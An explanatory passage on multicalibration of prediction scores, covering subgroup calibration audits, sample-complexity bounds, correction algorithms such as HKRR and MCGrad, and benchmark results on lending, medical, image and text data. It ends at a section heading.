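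Splitting the data and simulating the outcomes keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for any sample size, even if the error models are poor. Poor models only make the test less likely to find a real problem. Testing more error models reduces power only slightly, since the loss grows with the logarithm of their number. Feng and colleagues also describe a version that rotates the data between fitting the error models and testing them, which detects more problems but controls false alarms only approximately in small samples.

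Using different kinds of models to look for errors helps. In tests on a random forest, other random forests were bad at finding its errors because it had already learned the patterns they pick up. Kernel logistic regression, a different kind of model, usually found the errors.

In an audit of a San Francisco hospital's model for readmission within 30 days, the test detected patients whose risk the model overstated, and the evidence suggested that the group was small. The number of contacts a patient had had with the hospital was important in identifying the error. A classifier of toxic online comments understated the risk much more widely, and whether a comment related to Black identities was among the strongest indicators of the error. Feng and colleagues treat a model as adequately calibrated unless the data show otherwise, so a pass may mean only that there was too little data. The test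 also covers only groups that the recorded variables can describe.

### How far is a score from multicalibration?

For ordinary calibration, theorists measure how much a failing score has to change by its distance to calibration, the smallest average change in people's scores that would make the score perfectly calibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, found that both natural ways of extending this measure to many groups have serious defects.

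One extension calculates the distance in each group, multiplies it by the group's share of the population and takes the largest result. An optimiser can get stuck when minimising this worst-group distance. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young renters, older renters and older homeowners, with default risks of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.90. The groups to protect are renters and older people, which overlap because older renters belong to both. A single score would have to be 0.50 to be calibrated for renters and 0.55 to be calibrated for older people.

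Now let the scores be 0.50 for young renters, 0.525 for older renters and 0.55 for older homeowners. Both groups are nearly calibrated, and the worst-group distance is only 0.008. Any small change makes calibration worse for at least one group, so software that improves the scores in small steps will stop here. Yet the older renters' score is more than 0.30 above their true risk. Only the true risks have a distance of zero, and reaching them requires an average change of about 0.33. Derhake and colleagues note that the usual multicalibration algorithms avoid this problem because they don't work in such small steps.

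The other extension, the distance to multicalibration, measures the average change needed to make the score calibrated for all groups at once. It avoids these problems, but no finite sample can measure it. If the older homeowners' risk were exactly 0.80 and everyone had a score of 0.50, the average risk would be 0.50 among renters and 0.50 among older people, so the score would be perfectly multicalibrated and the distance would be zero.

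If the older homeowners' risk is instead 0.801, the average among older people is 0.5005. Raising their scores to match would give older renters a different score from young renters. The renters' scores would then have to be right for each age group separately, and 0.50 and 0.5005 are not. Only the true risks work for both groups, so the distance jumps from 0 to 0.30. To choose between the two answers, an auditor would have to know whether the homeowners' risk is exactly 0.80 or very slightly more. The same problem arises with 0.80001, so no amount of data is enough.

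Derhake and colleagues propose two repairs and prove them equivalent. One smooths out the jump by considering the distance under slightly different true risks. The other requires calibration in every intersection of the listed groups as well as in the groups themselves. Older renters then count as their own group, their score has to be 0.20, and the distance is about 0.30 whether the homeowners' risk is 0.80 or 0.801. The repaired distance is stricter than multicalibration on the original list, since a score can be multicalibrated on that list and still have a repaired distance of 0.30. This is arguably an advantage in fairness audits, because large errors in an intersection can go unnoticed when only the listed groups are checked.

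An auditor can estimate the repaired distance by dividing people by the combination of groups they belong to, measuring the distance to calibration within each combination, and averaging the results weighted by size. This is feasible for a handful of groups, but each added group can double the number of combinations. In the worst case, the sample needed to distinguish a distance of 0 from one of 0.5 grows exponentially with the number of groups. Real groups usually produce fewer combinations because some can't overlap, such as people under 30 and people over 60.

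### How much data it takes to learn a multicalibrated score

Building a score with low calibration error takes data, as does measuring that error. Theorists express the data needed to build one as the number of people with known outcomes that a learning method needs to get the error below some ε. For ordinary calibration, this number grows as ε⁻², since a method can estimate the overall base rate and give it to everyone. Multicalibration rules out this shortcut if the groups are varied enough.

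*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* settled how much more data multicalibration needs. Keeping the largest group-weighted ECE within ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ people. The proof constructs groups that force any learner to estimate the true risk to within ε at about 1/ε different points. Each estimate takes about ε⁻² people, so together they take about ε⁻³. The table applies these rates to an error of 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the real numbers would differ.

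| Task or method | Growth | People needed at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | ε⁻² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, the best possible | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, earlier randomised methods | ε⁻⁴ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original method | ε⁻⁷ | 1.28 billion |

The ε⁻³ result applies when the number of groups may grow as the target error ε shrinks, even if it grows only as a power of log(1/ε). If the list of groups is fixed, the required sample size returns to ε⁻², multiplied by as much as 2 to the power of the number of groups, because a learner can estimate one average for each combination of memberships. For ten groups, the multiplier can reach 1,024, so this approach needs less data than ε⁻³ only when ε is below about 0.001. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) finds a similar divide for forecasts made one at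 a time against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. The error need not grow faster than in ordinary calibration when the number of groups defined by people's characteristics is fixed, but it does when that number grows, even slowly.

The 8,000 people are also sampled from the whole population, and the 0.05 is a group's calibration error multiplied by its share of the population. To guarantee an error of 0.05 within a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the weighted error has to be 0.005, which takes 8 million people at the ε⁻³ rate. That is a worst case over all possible data. A hospital that cares about one known group can manage with far fewer, by collecting data on several hundred patients from that group.

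A learner that can go through the groups one at a time needs little extra data to handle more of them. Noarov and Roth's method needs on the order of ε⁻³ + ε⁻² log(number of groups) people, so at ε = 0.05, going from a thousand groups to a million adds about 2,800 people. But the method has to examine every group, which is impossible for a collection such as all small decision trees on a patient's record.

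*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) showed in October how to avoid this. An oracle here is a learning routine that takes weighted data and returns the group in the collection that fits them best, much as engineers train a model to predict another model's errors. The method needs about d/ε³ people, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the collection is. It equals the largest number of people that the groups can divide in every possible way. Earlier methods that relied on such a routine needed on the order of ε⁻⁷ people or more.

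With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 800,000 people, compared with about 48,000 for a learner that can examine every group. Okoroafor proves that, for collections that rich, no method that makes a reasonable number of calls to the routine can avoid needing this extra data. The number of calls is a bigger obstacle because it grows as d/ε⁶, which is 6.4 billion in this example. For now, the result matters more to theory than to a lender or a hospital.

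Okoroafor found that a regulator measuring a finished score's multicalibration error over a rich collection of subgroups may face a harder computation than the developer who built the score. For some collections, training a multicalibrated score is feasible, but even approximating the error of a given score is NP-hard. No algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution.

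A stricter measure, the swap error, is easier to compute. Ordinary multicalibration error is the largest total error of any one group across all scores, while the swap error allows a different group at each score. The auditor can therefore search each score separately, with two calls to the learning routine per score value. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if a regulator finds a low swap error, the ordinary error is low as well.

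## How does post-hoc correction work, and why should it not make predictions worse?

When an audit finds a calibration error too large to be noise, the developer can retrain the model or adjust the scores it outputs. Adjusting the scores is called post-hoc correction. It requires a calibration set, a group of people with known outcomes, ideally people the model did not train on. The methods range from a single curve with one adjustable number to thousands of small decision trees.

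### One curve for everyone

The simplest methods pass every score through the same curve. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, the temperature. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. A temperature above 1 suits an overconfident model. Temperature scaling cannot help when all the scores are too high, because it moves scores above and below 0.50 in opposite directions.

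Platt scaling adds a second number, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. For example, a lender whose scores match the Federal Reserve's broad measure of bad accounts (28%) could match the narrow measure (3.4%) by dividing everyone's odds by about 11. This would turn a score of 0.28 into 0.034. Fitting two numbers takes little data. Futami and Ishida have adapted both methods to weak labels, which record outcomes only indirectly.

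Isotonic regression assumes only that the outcome rate never falls as the score rises. It sorts people by score and pools neighbours wherever the rate goes down. If people with a score of 0.32 default at 40% and an equal number with 0.38 default at 30%, both groups get a corrected score of 0.35. The method can give wrongly ranked people the same score, but it cannot reverse their order. When there are few people to fit it on, it also fits the noise in their outcomes.

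All of these curves use only the score as input. In the example with two races and two sexes, the best curve leaves everyone's score at 0.30, so each of the four intersections is still off by 10 percentage points. A single curve reduces a group's error only when that error is part of a general one, such as overconfidence about everybody.

### One curve for each group

A developer can also fit a separate curve for each group. This is enough for the lender whose borrowers with a score of 0.30 defaulted at 25% in group A and 50% in group B, since one curve maps 0.30 to 0.25 and the other maps it to 0.50. Separate curves are the obvious choice when there are a few large groups that don't overlap.

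Fitting a separate correction curve for each group breaks down when people belong to several groups. In the earlier example, the default risks were 0.80 for young renters, 0.20 for older renters and 0.90 for older homeowners. If everyone starts with a score of 0.50, the curve for renters keeps it at 0.50 and the curve for older people raises it to 0.55, so an older renter would get two different scores.

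Applying the curves in turn doesn't help. If the curve for older people goes last, older renters move to 0.55 and young renters stay at 0.50. The scores for renters used to be right on average, but now 80% of the renters scored 0.50 default, and only 20% of those scored 0.55 do. The developer could fit a curve for every combination of groups, but many combinations would have too few people to fit one.

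### Find a gap, shift the scores, repeat

The first multicalibration algorithm also corrects groups in turn, but it goes back to check the earlier ones. Researchers call it HKRR, after Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum. It works on cells, where a cell is everyone in one group whose current score falls in one bin. In the version that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe, it goes as follows:

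1. Give everyone a score of 0.50.
2. Go through the cells and compare the average score in each with the outcome rate, skipping any cell that holds a very small share of its group.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, add it to the score of everyone in the cell, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.
5. Give everyone in each bin the bin's average score.

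When the tolerance and bin width are both 0.10, step 2 skips cells with less than 1% of their group. There are ten bins, so the skipped people make up at most 10% of the group, which the definition of multicalibration allows.

The renter example shows what repeating the corrections achieves. Suppose the tolerance is 0.04 and the bins are 0.05 wide. Everyone starts at 0.50, and the algorithm raises older people to 0.55. The renters still at 0.50 are now all young. Their gap is 0.30, so they move to 0.80. The renters at 0.55 are all older, and they move to 0.20. The only older people left at 0.55 are the homeowners, who move to 0.90. After four shifts, every score equals the true risk. "Older renters" was never on the list of groups, but the first shift gave older people a different score, which let the algorithm correct older renters separately.

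With a tolerance of 0.10, the algorithm would have stopped immediately. No group's average was off by more than 0.05, so the score of 0.50 for everyone was already multicalibrated to that tolerance.

The finished model is an ordered list of shifts. A new applicant starts with a score of 0.50, and the model adds each shift in turn if the applicant belongs to that shift's group and their current score is in its bin. Most later versions start from a trained model's scores instead of 0.50, but the argument for why the method works is the same.

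### Why each shift lowers the Brier score

Suppose a cell holds a share q of the population, and its outcome rate minus its average score is g. The algorithm adds g to every score in the cell. For a person with score f and outcome Y, the squared error goes from (Y − f)² to (Y − f − g)², which is a reduction of

2g(Y − f) − g².

The average of Y − f over the cell is g, by the definition of the gap. So the average reduction is 2g² − g² = g². Nobody outside the cell moves, and the Brier score of the whole population therefore falls by

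q × g².

Cutting off scores at 0 and 1 can't undo this. Every outcome is 0 or 1, so lowering a score of 1.03 to 1 moves it closer to the outcome, whichever it is.

The shifts must end because each one lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. Predicting 0.50 for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the smallest cell holds 0.1% of the population and the tolerance is 0.10, each shift lowers the score by at least 0.00001, so there can be at most 25,000 shifts from that starting point. Most cells are much larger than that, so a real run should need far fewer.

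In the example with two races and two sexes, everyone starts with a score of 0.30, and each of the four intersections holds 250 of the 1,000 people. If the list contains these intersections and the tolerance is 0.05, the algorithm makes four shifts.

| Cell | True rate | Shift | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.2100 |
| Women, race A | 20% | 0.30 to 0.20 | 0.2075 |
| Men, race A | 40% | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.2050 |
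| Women, race B | 40% | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.2025 |
| Men, race B | 20% | 0.30 to 0.20 | 0.2000 |

Each shift lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.10², or 0.0025. But accuracy at a threshold of 0.50 does not change, because the model predicts "no default" for everyone both before and after the shifts, and is correct for 70% of them. The lender with the 0.29 cut-off, which used to refuse everyone, now lends to 500 people, of whom 400 repay.

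### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof is about squared error in the whole population, with exact outcome rates. A developer has to estimate those rates from the calibration set. If the estimate is off by e, the shift reduces squared error by q × (g² − e²), so it helps only when the estimation error is smaller than the gap. In a cell of 50 people with an outcome rate near 30%, the estimate is typically off by about 0.065, so trying to repair a true gap of 0.03 there will usually make the scores worse. HKRR allows for this by requiring estimates accurate to within a quarter of the tolerance, and by shifting only when the true gap is at least half the tolerance.

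Reusing the same data adds to the problem. Each shift changes who is in which cell, so the algorithm chooses its next check based on the results of earlier ones, and its corrections can start to fit chance patterns in the data. Collecting fresh data for every check would be very expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit its current average score for a cell. If that score is close to the outcome rate, the algorithm is told only that it is close enough. Otherwise it receives the outcome rate with some random noise added. The algorithm receives a number only when it has to make a shift, and the proof limits the number of shifts. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much any one person's record can affect an answer.

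The formal theorem about accuracy is also weaker than the proof for a single shift. It guarantees that for any set of existing models there is an α-multicalibrated score whose squared error is less than 6α above that of the best model in the set. This requires the developer to add the old model's score bins to the list of groups, so that "people whose old score was between 0.3 and 0.4" counts as a group. With α = 0.05, the allowed increase is 0.30, which is more than the Brier score of a model that gives everyone 0.50 (0.25). Even with α = 0.01, it is six times the gain in the table above. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues claim that multicalibration loses essentially no accuracy, and I think the algebra of the single shift supports that claim better than this bound does.

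A companion result is more informative because it guarantees that large corrections reduce the squared error. The reduction is at least the average squared change in the scores, minus the sum of 4α and the bin width. If α and the bin width are both 0.01, a correction that changes every score by 0.30 must lower the squared error by at least 0.04.

Correction can still reduce accuracy at a threshold or make the ranking worse, because the proof covers only squared error. Suppose a cell contains equal numbers of people with scores of 0.46 and 0.54, whose true risks are 0.30 and 0.60. The average score is 0.50 and the average risk is 0.45, so the algorithm subtracts 0.05 from everyone's score. The scores become 0.41 and 0.49, and the average squared error in the cell falls by 0.0025. But at a threshold of 0.50, the model flagged the riskier half before the correction and flags nobody after it,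 so its accuracy in the cell drops from 65% to 55%. The ranking also gets worse if people outside the group have a score and a true risk of 0.50, because the correction puts them above people whose risk is 0.60.

The proof also compares the corrected score only with the same model before correction. Holding out data for calibration leaves less for training. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, point out that correction is useful only if the corrected model beats one trained on all the data. Hansen and colleagues found that it does not always do so.

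Finally, HKRR's last step removes the differences between scores within each bin. When defaults are as rare as in the Federal Reserve's narrow measure, bins of width 0.10 would give nearly all borrowers the same score. The Brier score would barely change, but the lender could no longer tell its safest customers from its riskiest.

### Correcting many groups at once

HKRR checks one group at a time, so its running time grows with the length of the list of groups. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with ordinary regression. At each score level, the algorithm fits a regression to the people who share that score, predicting their outcomes from their characteristics, and uses the predictions as their new scores. It then rounds the new scores to a fixed grid and repeats the process until the squared error stops falling.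 This is a form of boosting, which builds an accurate model out of many simple ones.

The method relies on the fact that a calibrated score is multicalibrated for a class of functions exactly when no function in the class predicts better than the score among the people at any one score level. The class has to allow rescaling and adding a constant, as linear functions and regression trees do. Suppose some function h correlates with the errors at a score level, so that the average of h × (Y − score) there is c. Adding the right multiple of h to the score then lowers the squared error at that level by c² divided by the average of h². If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and the group makes up a share r of the level and has a gap of g, the reduction is r × g², the same as from an HKRR shift.

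The class determines which errors the algorithm can repair. In the example with two races and two sexes, a linear regression without a term for the combination cannot improve the predictions, so the algorithm stops at 0.30 for everyone. A tree with two levels of splits can represent all four intersections and correct them in one round. Software that chooses one split at a time can still miss them, because splitting by race alone or sex alone does not improve the predictions. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the result is guaranteed to equal the true probabilities only if, wherever true risk varies, the class contains a model that predicts better than a constant. Adding more groups does not necessarily help, because predicting the base rate for everyone is already almost multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly drawn groups.

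*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) describes this family of algorithms as a game. One player sets the scores. The other, an auditor, picks a group, a score bin and a direction (too high or too low) to expose the largest error. If the scores were the true probabilities, the auditor would find no error, so the largest error it can find measures the multicalibration error.

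Algorithms differ in how the two players choose their moves. A best-response player makes the best move against the opponent's current one. A no-regret player adjusts gradually, so that over many rounds it does nearly as well as the best single move would have done. HKRR can be seen as pairing a no-regret developer, who sets the scores, with a best-response auditor. If the largest error the auditor finds is small on average over the rounds, it must be small in at least one round, and the developer can keep the scores from that round. Each person then gets one fixed score. If both players use no-regret methods, only the average over rounds is good, so the final model has to pick a round at random for each prediction, but this approach needs less data.

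The game view also produced better algorithms. For predictions over k possible outcomes, such as which of 1,000 diagnoses a patient has, the number of searches for a bad group grows with the logarithm of k (about 7) instead of k. Another algorithm protects small groups more by reducing a group's permitted total error with the square root of its share of the population, the same weighting that Guy and colleagues use in their metric. With a tolerance of 0.01, this limits the error in a group with 1% of the population to 0.10 per member, while the usual tolerance sets no limit.

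### Correcting without bins

All of these algorithms round the scores, and the developer has to choose the bin width in advance, with the same trade-off between noise and detail as in measuring the ECE. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, also object that decision-makers with different cut-offs may need more precision than any fixed set of bins provides.

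The method leaves the original score unrounded and adds a sum of small decision trees to it. Each tree checks whether the score is at least some value and whether the person is in some group, then adds one of four numbers depending on the results. Together the trees can apply a different correction to each group at each score. Standard software picks the trees in a single fit to minimise squared error.

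The guarantee uses HKRR's argument in reverse. If the multicalibration error were larger than α, some further correction would lower the squared error by more than α². So if a second fit could lower the squared error only slightly, the multicalibration error must also be small. It is at most √(g + r), where g is the most a second fit could lower the squared error and r is the increase in squared error from rounding the scores for the audit. If g is 0.0001 and r is 0.0008, the multicalibration error is at most 0.03. Jin and colleagues assume that a second fit would gain little, which held on the six tasks they tried. They also describe artificial cases where this assumption fails because the original score carries no information.

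MCGrad, the method Meta uses, drops the list of groups as well. The developer names only the characteristics to protect, such as age and country. It relies on gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small trees in which each one corrects some of the error left by those before it. As Tax and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works like this:

1. Split the labelled data into a training part and a validation part.
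2. Train gradient-boosted trees to correct the score, using each person's characteristics and their current score as inputs.
3. Multiply the corrected log-odds by whatever single number fits the training data best.
4. Measure the log loss on the validation part. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened.
5. If the loss fell, go back to step 2 with the new scores as inputs. If it rose, discard the latest round.
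6. Run the chosen number of rounds again on all the labelled data.

Because the current score is an input, a tree can isolate a region such as "over 60, with a score between 0.2 and 0.3", which is the kind of cell that HKRR checks. One round isn't enough, because the trees correct errors among people grouped by their old scores, and the corrections change those scores. Once the scores stop changing, the old and new groupings are the same and the result is multicalibrated. This argument assumes that the scores eventually stop changing.

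The multiplication in step 3 saves time. Boosting software shrinks each tree's correction to avoid fitting noise, so the total correction also comes out slightly too small. Without this step, the next round would use many of its trees to approximate the multiplication, which trees do poorly.

MCGrad also helps avoid overconfident predictions near 0 and 1. Among people with very low scores, a small set may contain no defaults by chance, and a tree could then lower their predicted risk to almost zero. MCGrad requires each set to have a minimum total of score × (1 − score), because a minimum number of people doesn't prevent this. By this measure, 1,000 people with scores of 0.001 count about as much as four people with scores of 0.50.

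If the first round doesn't lower the validation loss, MCGrad returns the original scores unchanged. Tax and colleagues conclude that MCGrad does not harm the original model. This is a reasonable safeguard for average performance, but a round that lowers the average loss would pass even if it made predictions worse for a small group.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon worked out in September 2026 what this kind of algorithm needs to achieve multicalibration. If the trees must apply a group's correction at all scores, the result is only multiaccurate. If they can also limit a correction to a range of scores, the result is multicalibrated once the developer rounds the final scores. This guarantee holds for the worst group, while the one Tax's team had proved holds on average over the groups.

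The final rounding is unavoidable. Suppose half of the people with a score of 0.30 instead have 0.3000000001, and the two halves default at 10% and 50%. No lender would notice the difference between the scores, but by the strict definition both are badly miscalibrated. Rounding merges the two groups, whose combined default rate is 30%. Since rounding happens only once, at the end, the developer can try several bin widths without retraining anything. However, the trees have to be complex enough to pick out narrow ranges of scores, so they need more data.

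### When to stop

In 2026, Ye and Li brought most of these boosting methods into a single theory that covers other losses as well as squared error. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, repeated correction converges to the best score achievable by adding together the available corrections. The result is calibrated for every such sum, not only for the corrections the algorithm tried. This guarantee adds a great deal when the corrections are trees, because sums of small trees can describe far more complicated groups than any one tree can. It adds little for a fixed list of groups, since sums of group corrections are still group corrections.

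In practice the algorithm stops when the largest error it can find falls below a tolerance. Ye and Li prove that stopping there guarantees multicalibration, but the guarantee is weaker when the search is worse. If the search reliably finds corrections at least half as strong as the best available, the guaranteed bound on the error is twice what it would be with a perfect search. If a weak search finds only small errors, that is therefore poor evidence that the score is calibrated.

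They also find a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, which is possible because the proof that every shift lowers the Brier score assumes the rates are known exactly. With a limited calibration set, more groups and finer bins mean smaller cells, and later corrections increasingly fit noise. In their simulations, squared error on new data fell at first, then rose if the corrections went on too long. The best stopping point came later when the calibration set was larger, so a hospital with a few thousand records should stop much sooner than Meta would.

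## Does correction lower the worst subgroup error in benchmarks, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Correction can only fix errors that remain after training, and some theorists expect few to remain in a well-trained model. Training lowers a model's average loss, and scores that are too high or too low for some group raise that loss. A model whose loss is close enough to the minimum possible therefore cannot be badly miscalibrated for any large group.

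### When training alone may be enough

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt turned this idea into a theorem about calibration within groups. The theorem bounds a group's calibration error in terms of the score's excess loss, which is how much higher its loss is than that of the true probabilities given each person's data and group.

For the Brier score the argument is short. The excess is the average of (f − f*)², where f is the score and f* the true probability. Call this average ε. If a group makes up a share γ of the population, the average of (f − f*)² among its members is at most ε/γ, even if all of the excess falls on them. Hence

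ECE in the group ≤ √(ε/γ).

With an excess of 0.001, the limit is 0.045 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.32 for a group that makes up 1% of it. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit for men and women, but almost none for a small intersectional subgroup. The theorem also requires the model to predict nearly as well as it would if it knew the group. If a model does not use race, and its other inputs reveal little about race, the excess may stay large however much data the developer collects.

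Błasiok and colleagues proved a related result for neural networks in 2023 and 2024. If a trained network is miscalibrated for a group that some small network could pick out, attaching the small network as a correction gives a slightly larger network with a lower loss. So if no slightly larger network has a much lower loss, the original must already be close to multicalibrated for such groups. This applies the argument behind HKRR to training itself. Hansen and colleagues point out that the proof assumes an idealised training procedure, and that real training may stop well short of the best network of a given size.

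### A large test on tables

In 2024, Hansen and colleagues checked whether real models meet these conditions by testing correction on nine datasets. Five were tables of the kind that banks and hospitals use. They cover incomes in California (about 196,000 people), mortgage applications in Texas (114,000), a Portuguese bank's marketing calls (45,000), credit card defaults in Taiwan (30,000) and American households' medical visits from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, or MEPS (11,000). Every group had to contain at least 0.5% of the records.

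For each table they trained six kinds of model: small neural networks, random forests, decision trees, logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each characteristic as separate evidence and tends to be overconfident. They trained one version on all the training data and left it uncorrected. For the others, they held back between 1% and 100% of the data for correction, and applied either HKRR, one of the game-based algorithms of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, or a single correction curve such as isotonic regression. In all, they ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models. For each method they reported results for the settings with the lowest worst-group error on a validation set, averaged over five random splits of the data.

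The table below shows results for four of the six models on MEPS. Each cell gives the max smECE, with the accuracy at a threshold of 0.50 in brackets.

| Model | No correction | HKRR | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Random forest | 0.083 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.101 (86.0%) | 0.084 (86.2%) |
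| Decision tree | 0.166 (85.0%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.186 (83.8%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

HKRR increased the network's worst-group error. The game-based method lowered it by 0.010, but results varied by about 0.015 between random splits, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. Naive Bayes started with very poor scores and improved a great deal under every method.

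Results on the other tables were similar, except for the Texas mortgages. Correction improved the networks by about 0.01 on the income, marketing and credit data, a gain Hansen and colleagues do not count as significant. On the Texas mortgages, they report gains of roughly 0.03 to 0.07 for networks, random forests and logistic regression, perhaps because the task was harder and the original scores were worse. Decision trees, naive Bayes and support vector machines almost always gained 0.05 or more on every table. The result for support vector machines means little, because Hansen and colleagues used the machines' yes-or-no outputs as scores of 1 and 0, and almost any correction improves on that.

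They repeated the tabular experiments with a second list of groups, including part-time workers, government employees and people under 21, and reached the same conclusions. They found that models calibrated overall tend to be fairly well multicalibrated too, as the theory suggests they might be.

### Why one result appears six times

In the table's HKRR column, all four models have an error of 0.104 and an accuracy of 83.5% after correction. The two models left out of the table have the same results, and the variation between random splits is also identical. This is odd, because a method that adjusts existing scores should not give the same result for a good network and a bad naive Bayes model.

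The experimental set-up suggests an explanation, although Hansen and colleagues do not give it. When they held back all of the training data for correction, they had none left to train a model, so they gave everyone a score of 0.50 and started HKRR from there. If holding back all of the data gave the lowest worst-group error on the validation set, HKRR's result would be the same whichever model it was supposed to correct.

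The accuracies fit this explanation. When HKRR starts from 0.50, its only information about each person is which of a dozen or so groups they belong to, so it can do little more than predict the average rate for those groups. Its accuracy should therefore be close to that of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Data | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Network, no correction | Network row, HKRR | Max smECE, before and after |
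|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 58.9% | 81.2% | 61.5% | 0.058, 0.063 |
| Marketing | 88.3% | 90.1% | 87.9% | 0.046, 0.039 |
| Credit | 77.9% | 81.9% | 78.1% | 0.061, 0.049 |
| Mortgages | 75.2% | 82.4% | 75.4% | 0.092, 0.076 |
| MEPS | 83.1% | 86.4% | 83.5% | 0.086, 0.104 |

On all five tables the "corrected network" is about as accurate as guessing. So naive Bayes's accuracy on MEPS probably rose from 71.4% to 83.5% because the original model was less accurate than guessing, not because HKRR repaired it.

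Sampling noise is probably part of the reason such a blunt score won on the validation set. The smallest group in the credit data, married people over 60, has 225 members, and the test set holds a fifth of the records, so it contains about 45 of them. By the 1/√n rule for ten bins, a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.15 in a group of 45, or a little less here because most credit scores are low. The network's max ECE over all the groups was 0.116, which could be entirely noise. If everyone in the group has nearly the same score, though, they all fall into one bin, and chance alone produces an ECE of only about 0.05. HKRR's max ECE was 0.057.

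Picking the settings with the lowest measured error therefore favours scores that barely distinguish between people. A developer who copied this selection rule could end up with a model that refuses or accepts nearly everyone. On the income data, the rule lowered accuracy by 20 points and left the worst group no better off.

### What the correction itself costs

Results from holding back a moderate share of the data for correction are a better guide to the loss in accuracy. Hansen and colleagues varied this share for the network on the Texas mortgages. The worst-group error was lowest when they trained on 60% of the data and used 40% for correction. Accuracy was highest when they trained on 90% and used 10% for correction, about 2 points higher than with the 60/40 split.

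Part of this accuracy loss comes from training on less data, which is separate from any harm the correction does to the scores. The trade-off was clearest with 40% to 80% of the data held back from training, which is more than most developers would hold back. Some corrections reduced accuracy only slightly. On the same mortgage data, HKRR cut the random forest's worst-group error from 0.088 to 0.047 while accuracy fell from 86.8% to 86.2%.

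The proof for HKRR covers only the Brier score, so accuracy is a harsher test than the one HKRR is guaranteed to pass. Hansen and colleagues did not report Brier scores in their results tables, so their benchmark gives little evidence about whether the guarantee holds in practice.

Reusing the training data for correction avoids having to hold data back, but it did not help, or did harm, in the vast majority of cases. Networks usually fit their training data so closely that they look calibrated on it, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct. On the mortgage data, reuse did about as well as holding data back for most models, and it improved the network corrected with HKRR by about 0.025. On the credit data, it made many models worse by 0.05 to 0.10.

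### Images and text

Correction did better on larger datasets of images and text. Hansen and colleagues tested it on images of celebrity faces and on Camelyon17, which contains about 456,000 images of lymph node tissue, some with tumours. For text, they used Amazon reviews and online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Their models had up to about 90 million parameters, far more than the models for tables.

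HKRR lowered the worst-group error in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on Camelyon17, where a vision transformer's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. The groups there were hospitals and tissue slides, so the result reflects consistency between laboratories more than fairness between people. On the Amazon reviews, where groups were reviews containing words such as "book" or "food", HKRR cut the error from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

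These gains are evidence against the theory that large networks become multicalibrated by themselves. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the networks had not learned to identify these groups. The datasets also had more records, so real errors could be distinguished from noise and HKRR had enough people in each cell to estimate the right shift.

### How close does one curve come?

Isotonic regression applies one curve to everybody without using group membership, yet it often lowered the worst-group error nearly as much as methods that do use it. On MEPS, it lowered naive Bayes's worst-group error from 0.287 to 0.122. On the mortgage data, the random forest's error fell to 0.048, almost the same as HKRR's 0.047. Isotonic regression also lowered the worst-group error in four of the six experiments on images and text. On the toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, compared with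 0.043 for HKRR. The groups in that dataset were comments mentioning identities such as Muslim, Black or LGBTQ people. Much of the error for these groups must have been overconfidence or underconfidence that the model showed for all comments.

Isotonic regression also needs no tuning. Trying every setting of one multicalibration method on 100,000 records took one to two hours, and the best settings for game-based methods included at least 15 different combinations across 30 tabular experiments. Hansen and colleagues advise running isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group is then good enough, which is sensible because the check takes little compute. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon still cited the result in September 2026 as evidence that simple calibration can beat splitting the data on some tasks.

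Logistic regression, like the additive model that predicted 0.30 for everyone, misses combinations of characteristics unless someone includes them. No single recalibration curve can correct the resulting errors, but HKRR could on the two largest tabular datasets.

| Logistic regression | No correction | HKRR | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.063 (77.9%) | 0.037 (78.3%) | 0.066 (77.5%) |
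| Mortgages | 0.101 (82.7%) | 0.040 (83.0%) | 0.087 (83.2%) |

HKRR cut the worst-group error by about 40% on the income data and 60% on the mortgage data, and accuracy rose slightly on both. These are the clearest successes for multicalibration among the tabular results, and they came with a simple base model and over 100,000 records.

### MCGrad's results

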